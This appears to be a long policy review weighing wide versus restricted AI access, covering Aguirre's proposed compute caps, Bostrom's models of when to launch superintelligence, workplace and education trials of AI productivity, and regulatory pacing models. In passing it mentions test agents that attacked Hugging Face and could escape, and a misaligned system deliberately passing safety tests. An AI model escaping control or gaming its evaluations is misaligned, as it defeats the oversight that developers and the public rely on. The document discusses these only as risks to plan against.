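The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to keep AI at the stage where people direct it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence by three properties: autonomy, generality, and intelligence at or above the level of the best people. He would allow systems with one or two of these, such as a brilliant protein-design program that is narrow, or a very capable general assistant if a person guides each step. A system with all three could replace a person entirely, and he thinks it would absorb its users' power rather than add to it.

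He proposes four measures to prevent such systems:

- Developers report how much computing they use to train and run AI, and regulators verify the figures.
- Law and security features in the chips cap both amounts.
- Developers who combine the three properties are liable for any harm, even if they weren't careless, while safer designs get legal protection.
- Stricter safety requirements apply as a system's risk increases.

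Aguirre considers the caps enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. He wants AI tools that stay within the caps to spread widely and improve medicine, education and science.

Supporters of wide access object that such limits would be hard to maintain. A developer can turn a tool into an agent by writing software that feeds its answers back to it and lets it act on them. A fixed cap on computing also weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed to train a system of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that needs 27 times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in three years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. Aguirre's limit on the computing used to run AI helps with both problems, since agents that work for hours need a lot of computing, but regulators would have to keep lowering that limit too.

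Autonomy also makes AI useful to people who can't supervise it well. An experienced programmer can guide a coding tool step by step, but a shopkeeper who has never programmed may need an agent that builds, tests and repairs the whole stock-control system. If only tools are available, the gains will go disproportionately to people who already have the skills to direct them. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but the agents that completed 41.3 per cent of the freelance projects are already fairly autonomous and general. To stay within his line, developers may now have to withdraw existing products as well as refrain from building new ones.

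Aguirre's plan preserves much of what supporters of wide distribution want, because nearly everyone could have very capable tools. Its limit on more independent systems isn't necessarily permanent, since he allows that humanity may eventually choose to build them once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. The main difference from the two-step view is that Aguirre's limit stays unless people make that choice, whereas under Altman's plan wide distribution of superintelligence follows once alignment is solved.

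### A long halt and enhanced people first

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, whether one careful company had it or eight billion people did. They therefore object to building it at all, however widely it would be distributed.

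Their ban has no end date, but Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. People would then become more capable by biological means before having to control a machine far more capable than anyone alive today.

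This would take decades, because the engineered children would have to grow up. A small team of geniuses also wouldn't make most people more capable. Everyone else would depend on the team's judgement, much as they would on a developer's during an interim period. Enhancing the whole population would avoid this dependence, but it would cost far more and take longer.

Bostrom's reply to a permanent ban is that people also die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or 1.2 billion over 20 years, and a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that building it immediately kills everyone. Building it then increases life expectancy if

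(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the medical hopes. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk so high that even Bostrom's 97 per cent limit may not change their minds. His calculation also counts only people who are alive now. Someone who cares equally about future generations would see extinction as a much greater loss, and may accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so his result doesn't rule out delaying it to make it safer.

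His reply is also an argument for building superintelligence, not for distributing it. Everyone could gain Bostrom's 1,400 years by sharing in the benefits of superintelligence, without having access to the system itself. Supporters of wide distribution need a further reason to give people that access, such as the value of directing the system themselves or the danger of leaving it with a few owners.

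## Evidence on whether access to AI makes people more capable

Supporters of wide distribution assume that AI makes its users more capable. Researchers can test this by giving AI to some people and not others, then comparing their work. This comparison shows how much people produce while they have AI. Researchers must take the AI away and retest people to find out whether the people themselves have improved, and fewer studies do this. Trials also take months or years to run and publish, so most results describe models at least a generation old.

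### Output at work

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its software engineers two agents that write and run code, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers who used an agent in the first full week of January, and estimated what they would have produced otherwise from the records of colleagues who used neither. Over almost four months, the users completed 24 per cent more pull requests (sets of changes to the shared code) than estimated, with a 95 per cent interval of 14.5 to 33.7 per cent. The gain did not clearly fade during that period.

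The engineers chose whether to use an agent, so those who did may have been about to get more done anyway. The researchers repeated the calculation with a pretend start date in October 2025 and found no effect. Engineers also completed 50 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one, though they may have had easier tasks in the weeks of heavy use. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. A pull request can be trivial or important, so the study is fairly good evidence that output rose but weaker evidence of what the extra output was worth.

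*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, and when it was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

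Those models are now very old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

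METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4 per cent less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided.

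Suppose AI halves the time a software developer spends on half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves 25 per cent of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the tasks on which AI doesn't help, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimate. The same problem will affect other trials as AI spreads, because researchers need people who are willing to go without it. An AI company that restricts access to a new model could avoid this problem by choosing some early users by lottery, which would also provide much better evidence about the model's benefits.

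*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In August 2024, 302 of 647 customer-service workers began supervising an AI agent that handled standard requests, while still handling other requests themselves. The other workers handled all requests themselves. Supervised chats were shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem, but customers rated these chats much lower.

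The workers could usually rescue a chat when the agent hit a technical problem. They were less successful, and made less effort, when a monitoring program called them in because the customer was already annoyed. But they paid more attention to the requests that the agent couldn't handle. Across all chats, service became faster and its quality hardly changed. The agent is now old and was eligible for less than 10 per cent of chats, but the trial shows a difficulty with asking people to step in only after a machine has failed.

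*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), the best-known workplace study, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore, so this was a fairly clear case of augmentation. With its help, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour.

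Gains on one task can still be small across a whole job. If a task takes a tenth of someone's week and AI cuts that time by a quarter, they save 2.5 per cent of the week. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven Danish occupations in which users reported saving about 2.8 per cent of their working hours. That study covered chatbots. Agents that can take over more of a job may save more time. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that earlier productivity research tested chat or code-completion tools rather than agents.

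### Who gains

Researchers have found that AI can either narrow or widen the gap between weaker and stronger workers. It could narrow the gap by supplying what weaker workers lack, or widen it by rewarding people who can tell good answers from bad ones.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 experiment in which 1,174 Argentine adults worked on a business problem. They read an e-mail from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. Without it, people who had completed more than half of a degree scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less education. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.83 in the more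 educated group, which closed three-quarters of the gap.

The results of older trials are mostly similar. When 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, the weaker performers improved by about 43 per cent and the stronger ones by 17 per cent, according to Cruces and colleagues' review of earlier work. In the customer-support study, the less skilled agents resolved 30 per cent more issues per hour, and agents with two months of experience did as well with AI as those with more than six months did without it. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) likewise found signs in an Alibaba trial that AI can disrupt how top performers work.

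A trial in Kenya had the opposite result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 entrepreneurs and gave some of them access to a business adviser that ran on GPT-4. The published version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with AI, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15 per cent better.

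The stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice. But according to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), the stronger ones were more likely to carry out advice specific to their business, and the weaker ones to follow generic recommendations.

The value of advice can depend on which suggestions a person follows. Suppose a shopkeeper receives ten suggestions, six of which would each raise monthly profit by $10 and four of which would each lower it by $15. Following all ten would leave profit unchanged. Rejecting three of the bad suggestions and following the rest would raise profit by $45 a month, while rejecting three of the good ones and following the rest would lower it by $30.

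*Verified, not generated* (2026) uses this difference in judgement to explain why the trials' results differ. AI helped weaker workers most when it contained expertise they lacked, or when its answers were reliably good, because users could then do well by accepting them. The results were worse when users had to decide which answers to trust. On a task that GPT-4 couldn't do well, even the Boston consultants were less likely to find the right answer with AI than without it.

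Two studies of teaching fit this explanation. American tutors who received expert-like suggestions during their sessions taught better, and the least experienced improved most. Turkish teachers who received a general AI tool mostly used it to generate materials, which they changed little, and the students of the weaker teachers then scored lower. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed both studies at Stanford in November 2026, caution that the tools and tasks differed in too many ways to be sure of the cause. The Kenyan result could also have other causes, such as struggling businesses having less money to spend on advice that suited them.

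If the explanation is right, agents may be more useful to people who understand the problem, because someone has to specify the work and check the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent did more work per instruction when users knew more about the subject. The guide *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026) reports that novices' sessions verifiably succeeded about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for everyone else. These are not trial results, so novices may have attempted different tasks. The expertise need not be in programming. An accountant, for example, can know exactly what a reconciliation program should do without being able to write one, and people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks.

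Judging AI's answers may also be a skill that people can learn separately. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), students, mostly of engineering, studied a technical subject for three days, with or without ChatGPT. The students who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. Giving students a map of the main concepts made their results less unequal. This supports Engelbart's view that training determines much of what people get from a machine.

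Better AI will probably change who gains. As AI becomes reliable at a task, accepting its answers becomes safer and weaker users catch up. But people can then attempt harder tasks, where judgement matters again. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality can rise and fall as AI improves, depending on whether people who are good at one task are also good at others.

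### What remains when the AI is gone

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how practising with AI affected the mathematics skills of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, who later took an exam without it. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those who had only their books and notes, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Another group used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. They scored 127 per cent higher in practice but about the same as the book group in the exam, so this version avoided the harm without measurably improving their mathematics.

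Results since Bastani and colleagues' 2023 trial have been more varied. By the end of June 2026, the Stanford team had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Walker and colleagues found that students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, though neither use helped consistently.

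In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay about it. Those with AI knew more about the subject immediately afterwards, and still did a week later without it. But students who had mainly used AI to draft the essay lost their advantage when they had to write another one unaided. Students chose how to use AI, so those who asked it for explanations instead may simply have been more interested.

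Another study compared text problems with graph problems on an American mathematics practice platform. Students could paste text problems into a chatbot more easily than problems with graphs. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and their results on text problems in supervised tests got worse relative to graph problems. This suggests that students skipped some of the work they would have learned from.

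Withholding answers doesn't always help, however. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately received GPT-5's answers and explanations did better on a later test than those who first had to work through hints. This may be because students learn more from a good explanation than from struggling with a wrong idea. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether any of these gains last long.

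Some workers also keep part of their gain after losing access to AI. When the assistant in the customer-support study broke down, agents who had been using it still resolved issues faster than they had before they had it. The effect was strongest among those who had followed its suggestions closely, so they seem to have learned from them. In Argentina, participants answered further questions about the business problem after losing the assistant. Less educated participants who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, compared with a gain of 1.24 while they had AI. People who had used AI heavily did much better on these questions only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves. But the questions came immediately and concerned the same problem, so the study did not test whether anyone had become better at solving new ones.

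Experienced professionals can lose skills too. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the tool arrived and 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

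The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The tool was also an image detector, not a chatbot. Still, these doctors were very experienced, and the apparent loss took only months. The loss may not matter much to patients if the AI is always available and reliable, but it matters a great deal if a hospital loses its connection or if doctors are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

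### Why people might use too much AI

People who lose practice by using AI may accept the loss because the immediate benefit is larger. That would be sensible if only they were affected, but in the model in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026), other people lose too. When people investigate unfamiliar problems, they also teach junior colleagues, record their reasoning and discover which ideas fail. Because many of these benefits go to others, individuals have too little reason to keep investigating such problems themselves.

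In the model, z is the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is how much people explore and experiment for themselves. With the numbers Battu uses as an illustration, capacity changes over time as

dz/dt = 4s × z² × (1 − z) − (1 − s) × z

The first part is what people gain through practice, and the second is what they lose without it. Because z² is very small when z is small, people who have lost most of their capacity find it hard to rebuild. Battu argues that this happens because learning depends on mentors, established routines and existing knowledge, which disappear along with the skill.

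AI use, a, also runs from 0 to 1 and reduces exploration, so that s = 0.85 − 0.6a. Without AI, capacity can settle at about 0.95, and at a = 0.5 it can still settle at 0.71. Once a passes about 0.58, no positive level is stable, and capacity falls towards zero. Giving up AI may then fail to restore capacity, because below about 0.05 it keeps falling even without AI until somebody rebuilds it through training or apprenticeships.

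Battu then compares the best level of AI use for an individual and for society. Both calculations count the same immediate benefit, but the one for society gives future capacity a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.035 for the individual. With these weights, the best level for society is about 0.47, while an individual does best by using AI as much as possible. If everyone uses AI that much, society passes the point of collapse.

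These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. The collapse also depends on the assumption that lost capacity is especially hard to rebuild, which nobody has tested for AI. The model also assumes that AI replaces exploration. If AI instead helps people compare hypotheses or learn about unfamiliar fields, using it more increases their capacity, and individuals may use AI too little. The trials with students suggest that both can happen, depending on what people ask AI to do.

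The model supports protecting practice, for example by having doctors regularly work without AI or by asking students for their own diagnosis first. It gives weaker support for an interim period, because if existing AI models already replace practice, delaying the next one does not bring it back.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in the global North, the group of mostly richer countries, used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14 per cent in the global South. The gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. Factors other than income also affect use, which reached about 64 per cent in the United Arab Emirates but only 28 per cent in the United States, although American companies build most of the leading models.

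Anthropic's 2025 data on the use of its Claude models show a similar pattern. Countries with 1 per cent higher income per person had about 0.7 per cent more use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person. The data exclude the many people who use other companies' models, including free ones.

Differences in use can cancel out the equalising effect seen in trials. If every user in the global South gained as much as the less educated Argentines did, and every user in the global North gained as much as the more educated ones, each user in the South would gain more. But 14 per cent of people in the South use AI, compared with 25 per cent in the North, so the North would still pull further ahead, with an average gain per working-age person of 0.21 standard deviations against 0.17 in the South. Participants in the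 Argentine trial also needed a personal computer, which excluded many of the people with the least access.

Within countries, better-paid people may also start sooner. A Danish survey from the winter of 2023–24 found that workers who used ChatGPT had already earned slightly more than similar workers before it existed. At Microsoft, which paid for the tools, junior engineers who used agents gained more than mid-level engineers who did, but juniors' odds of trying Copilot CLI were 13 to 14 per cent lower. Colleagues seemed to matter much more than seniority. If over a quarter of an engineer's wider team already used the tool, the engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as in a team where nobody did. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not tell whether engineers copied each other or similar people worked together. But if people learn about AI mainly from colleagues, a low price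 will not be enough to spread it evenly.

### Output, ability and gaps

There is good evidence that AI raises people's output while they use it for customer service, writing and well-defined business problems, where trials have found large gains. In programming, the Microsoft study and METR's second trial both point towards a gain, but its size is uncertain. The main doubts are about the quality of the work and how much of a whole job AI speeds up. Few trials have tested recent agents, which may matter most for decisions about access.

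The evidence that AI raises a person's own ability is much weaker. Some students and workers keep part of the gain for a short time, others learn less than they would have without AI, and the Polish doctors may have lost a skill they already had. Augmentation does not require a lasting gain, but people who lose access to AI when they are out of practice could be less capable than before they started using it.

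Trials show that wide access to AI can narrow gaps between people when access is equal, the task is clear and the AI is reliable. But the Kenyan trial shows that equal access can also widen a gap. Outside trials, access and use are already unequal, and restricting a model to approved users would probably make use more unequal. A general release, however, would not by itself give weaker entrepreneurs like those in the Kenyan trial better judgement about which advice to follow.

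## Formal models of how long to wait

Trials can show what people would lose by waiting for a new AI system. To decide how long to wait, someone also has to estimate how quickly the danger falls in the meantime. Bostrom and several economists have built mathematical models of this trade-off. The models show which estimates matter most, but they can't supply them.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

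One invented example can explain the first three models. A country can release an AI system in one city, in ten cities or nowhere, and it can't undo a release. There is a 60 per cent chance that the system is beneficial, in which case each city that has it gains $1 million a year. Otherwise, each of those cities loses $2 million a year. The country is planning for the next two years.

On average, a city with the system loses $0.2 million a year (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2). Releasing it in all ten cities at once would lose an average of $4 million over the two years, so not releasing it at all is better. Whether the country can do even better depends on how it learns.

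In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's harms as time passes. Suppose researchers will know within a year whether the system is harmful, even if nobody uses it. The country should then wait, and release the system everywhere if it proves harmless. Waiting gives the country a 60 per cent chance of gaining $10 million in the second year, which is worth $6 million on average. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns little by little, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually.

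The economist Joshua Gans (2025) considers harms that people discover through use. The country then learns nothing by waiting a year and faces the same bad odds. Releasing the system in one city loses $0.2 million on average in the first year but shows whether the system is beneficial. If it is, the other nine cities get it too, and the country gains $10 million in the second year. If not, the first city loses another $2 million. The average total is −0.2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2, or $5 million, which the country would forgo by holding back.

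| Policy | Average gain if waiting reveals the harm | Average gain if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | $0 | $0 |
| All ten cities at once | −$4 million | −$4 million |
| One city first | $5 million | $5 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | $6 million | $0 |

Most real systems have dangers of both kinds. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can explain how to make a virus, but not how it will affect employment. The case for a trial also depends on the harm staying in one city. If a single release could start an epidemic, a trial in one city would put the country at the same risk as a trial in ten.

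### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and a regulator sets the rules. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it suffers less than society does if the technology is harmful, or gains disproportionately if it is beneficial. Because the regulator can't see what the firm knows or exactly what it wants, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result.

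The resulting rule is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows and could still learn, and sets that level as the cap. The firm can scale up to the cap without paying anything, but no further. Good news raises the cap, while bad news only stops it from rising, since nobody can reverse what the firm has already done.

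In the example where only use reveals the harm, the cap is one city in the first year. It rises to ten in the second year if the results are good and otherwise stays at one. If the firm bears only a quarter of any harm, it expects to gain $0.4 million per city per year (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5), so without a cap it would release the system in all ten cities immediately.

With the cap, the country gets at least the $5 million it would expect if the regulator controlled the system directly. If the firm knows nothing extra, it goes up to the cap and the country gets exactly that. If the firm knows that the system is harmful, it releases nothing, because even a quarter of the harm would be a loss, and the country avoids a trial the regulator would have run. A firm that always knew the truth in advance would raise the country's average gain to $6.6 million. The general proof uses the same idea that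 when a firm more eager than society chooses to stay below the cap, society is better off too. No rule can guarantee more than the cap does, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't.

Other rules have an equally good worst case, but the regulator would later want to change them. For example, if it also promised the firm a bonus for reaching the cap, the bonus could persuade a firm with bad private news to go ahead anyway, so the regulator would later do better to cancel it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator this kind of reason to abandon it. They call the second property time-consistency, and it is valuable for AI because few governments can bind their successors.

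The guarantee is only that the country will do no worse than the regulator would have done alone with the same information. A regulator with poor information will set a poor cap, and the country may still do badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them, as do the laboratories' pacing proposals.

Waiting can reveal a danger and also give people time to remove it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, provided that it does so no faster at a larger scale. Bostrom and the economist Li Gan centre their models on this second benefit of waiting.

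### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 97 per cent limit comes from comparing two extremes, building superintelligence immediately and never building it. If research can make superintelligence safer, waiting a few years may be better than either.

To find the best date, Bostrom gives each person a constant chance of dying each year. Before the launch it is m₀ = 1/40, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average. After a successful launch it falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. A failed launch kills everyone. The risk of failure, p, falls as safety research continues. If it starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate g, then after t years it is

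p = p₀ × e^(−gt)

The aim is to maximize the average remaining lifespan of people alive now. One can find the best time to launch by asking what would change if the launch were delayed by a short time dt.

- The launch becomes safer by g × p × dt. Since a successful launch is worth 1,400 years, this adds g × p × 1,400 × dt years.
- People are alive during the wait, which adds dt years.
- A share m₀ × dt of people die before the launch. Each of them loses a 1 − p chance of 1,400 years, so the loss is m₀ × (1 − p) × 1,400 × dt years.

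Waiting is worthwhile while the two gains are larger than the loss. Dividing everything by 1,400 × dt and rearranging gives a stopping rule, which is to launch as soon as

p ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀)

Bostrom's appendix has an equivalent formula for the launch date. If safety research achieves nothing, g is zero and the rule gives the same 97 per cent as before. Faster research lowers the acceptable risk, because each extra month of waiting then reduces the risk more.

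| Rate g | Fall in risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 0.03 | 3% | 44% | None | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 3 to 4 months | 14 years |
| 0.3 | 26% | 7.5% | 3.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 9 months | 12 months |

The longest waits are in the middle of each column because waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths when research is very slow, and the work is soon done when research is very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern and concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

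If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a rate of 0.3, about 8 per cent of people would die of ordinary causes during the 3.3-year wait. But the launch would be much safer, so the average person's chance of living to see it succeed would rise from 80 to 85 per cent.

Bostrom then relaxes several assumptions. Some people care less about years in the distant future, which makes a very long life less attractive and a delay more acceptable. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the 3.3-year wait becomes about 3.6 years, and the wait of a few months in the third row becomes almost two and a half years. People may also be averse to gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Allowing for this aversion lengthens the wait somewhat.

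If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people should be less patient, but only up to a point. With a 3 per cent discount rate and g at 0.3, someone facing a 20 per cent risk should still wait about ten months, no matter how good life would be afterwards, because a failed launch would deprive them of that life too.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. People with poor lives also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that a government that gave extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner, although this assumes they would receive the treatments.

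### Pausing with a finished system

In a later version of the model, Bostrom separates the time needed to build the system from a deliberate pause between completing it and fully deploying it. This pause resembles an interim period.

He expects safety research to go fastest at the beginning of the pause. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over to the advanced one. Once they have the advanced system, they can run it under tight controls, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to help with the research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, after which only fundamental problems remain.

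Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready. It falls at 70 per cent a year for three months, to about 15 per cent, then at 25 per cent a year for the next twelve months, to about 11 per cent, and at 5 per cent a year after that. Under the stopping rule, it is best to keep waiting while research is fast. Once research slows to 5 per cent a year, the acceptable risk rises from 8 to 32 per cent, which is above the remaining 11 per cent, so the best pause is fifteen months. Another year of waiting would reduce the risk by only about half a percentage point, and 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year.

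Bostrom finds that a pause of months or a few years is best in a wide range of cases. In many of them it is also best to finish the system sooner than planned, because the time saved in development is more useful during the pause that follows. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, so he and Bostrom disagree about when a delay does the most good.

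Bostrom's advice depends on researchers being able to study the finished system safely. In his model, a system that nobody has launched can't cause the catastrophe itself. He allows that nearly finished systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make weapons, and finds that doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in a test. If a much more capable system escaped in the same way, the pause would not protect against it.

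### Tests instead of a date

A fixed date for the end of a pause ignores what researchers learn during it. Bostrom therefore also models a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is. The initial risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, all equally likely. Each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

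Before any test, the average risk is 50 per cent. Passing one test would lower the estimate to about 20 per cent, because the most dangerous systems would almost certainly have failed, and failing would raise it to about 80 per cent. The developer therefore learns a lot from one result about whether the system is very dangerous, but much less about whether a fairly safe system has a risk of 10 or 20 per cent, since it would pass 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second.

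The best policy is to launch early if the system repeatedly passes safety tests and to keep working on it if it fails. In most of Bostrom's cases, this means launching within a year or two, unless the system started out very dangerous. The policy could determine when to end the wait, but it requires a test that a misaligned system can't deliberately pass and a developer willing to delay when the system fails.

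### How a pause can backfire

So far, the person choosing the date has had complete control over it. Bostrom warns that nobody does, and that an attempt to pause could leave the world worse off than no pause at all. Some of his reasons concern what happens to AI development:

- If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help.
- Work may move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries.
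- An exemption for national security may move the work into the military, where outsiders can see less of it.
- If chips and methods keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively once it ends.

He also worries that the pause won't end. When the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so it is tempting to wait one more day, and then another. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. The people in charge may also be mostly healthy and comfortable, with little reason to hurry.

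These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but at present it could last only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but with more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and indefinite extension. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, but if it were enforced tightly, there would be nowhere for development to resume. For these reasons, he says his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy.

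### Risk ceilings and deadlines

Bostrom treats the rate at which safety research reduces the risk as known. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows this rate. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without letting development fall so far behind that a rival takes the lead.

In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Operating a capable system and moving to a stronger one are both dangerous, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. Gan takes most of the numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project. In the model, it would take 18 months without regulation to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything,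 with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI on the way. If the leading developer stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

The two promises can then conflict:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Safety research has to halve the danger almost six times.
2. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take nearly three months at Gan's best-fitting estimate of the research's productivity. The whole task would take at least 17.2 months.
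3. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 that the rival's position allows.
4. If the research were less than 0.57 times as productive as estimated (17.2 divided by 30), even 30 months would be too short. No rule could then keep both promises.

A productivity of 0.57 isn't enough in practice, because some of the computing power has to go to building the more capable system. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough. The developer can spend the first year only on safety research, then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so capabilities research that would have taken half of the computing power now takes an eighth, and safety research gets the rest. Nobody knows whether a suitable rule exists for productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

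At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. But customers get no AI services for 30 months, which would mean withdrawing existing services as well as withholding new ones. Over two years, all the value of those services is lost. Over five years, Gan puts the loss at only 13 per cent, because most of the value comes near the end, when there is far more computing power.

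Customers would lose much less value under the promises if there were better evidence about safety research. If the regulator were sure that productivity was at least as high as estimated, the first stage could last seven and a half months and customers could keep 39 per cent of the computing power afterwards. They would lose about 4 per cent of the five-year value, though still about half of the two-year value. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8 per cent. Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether a year or two of alignment research would be enough, and Gan's results show that much depends on which of them is right.

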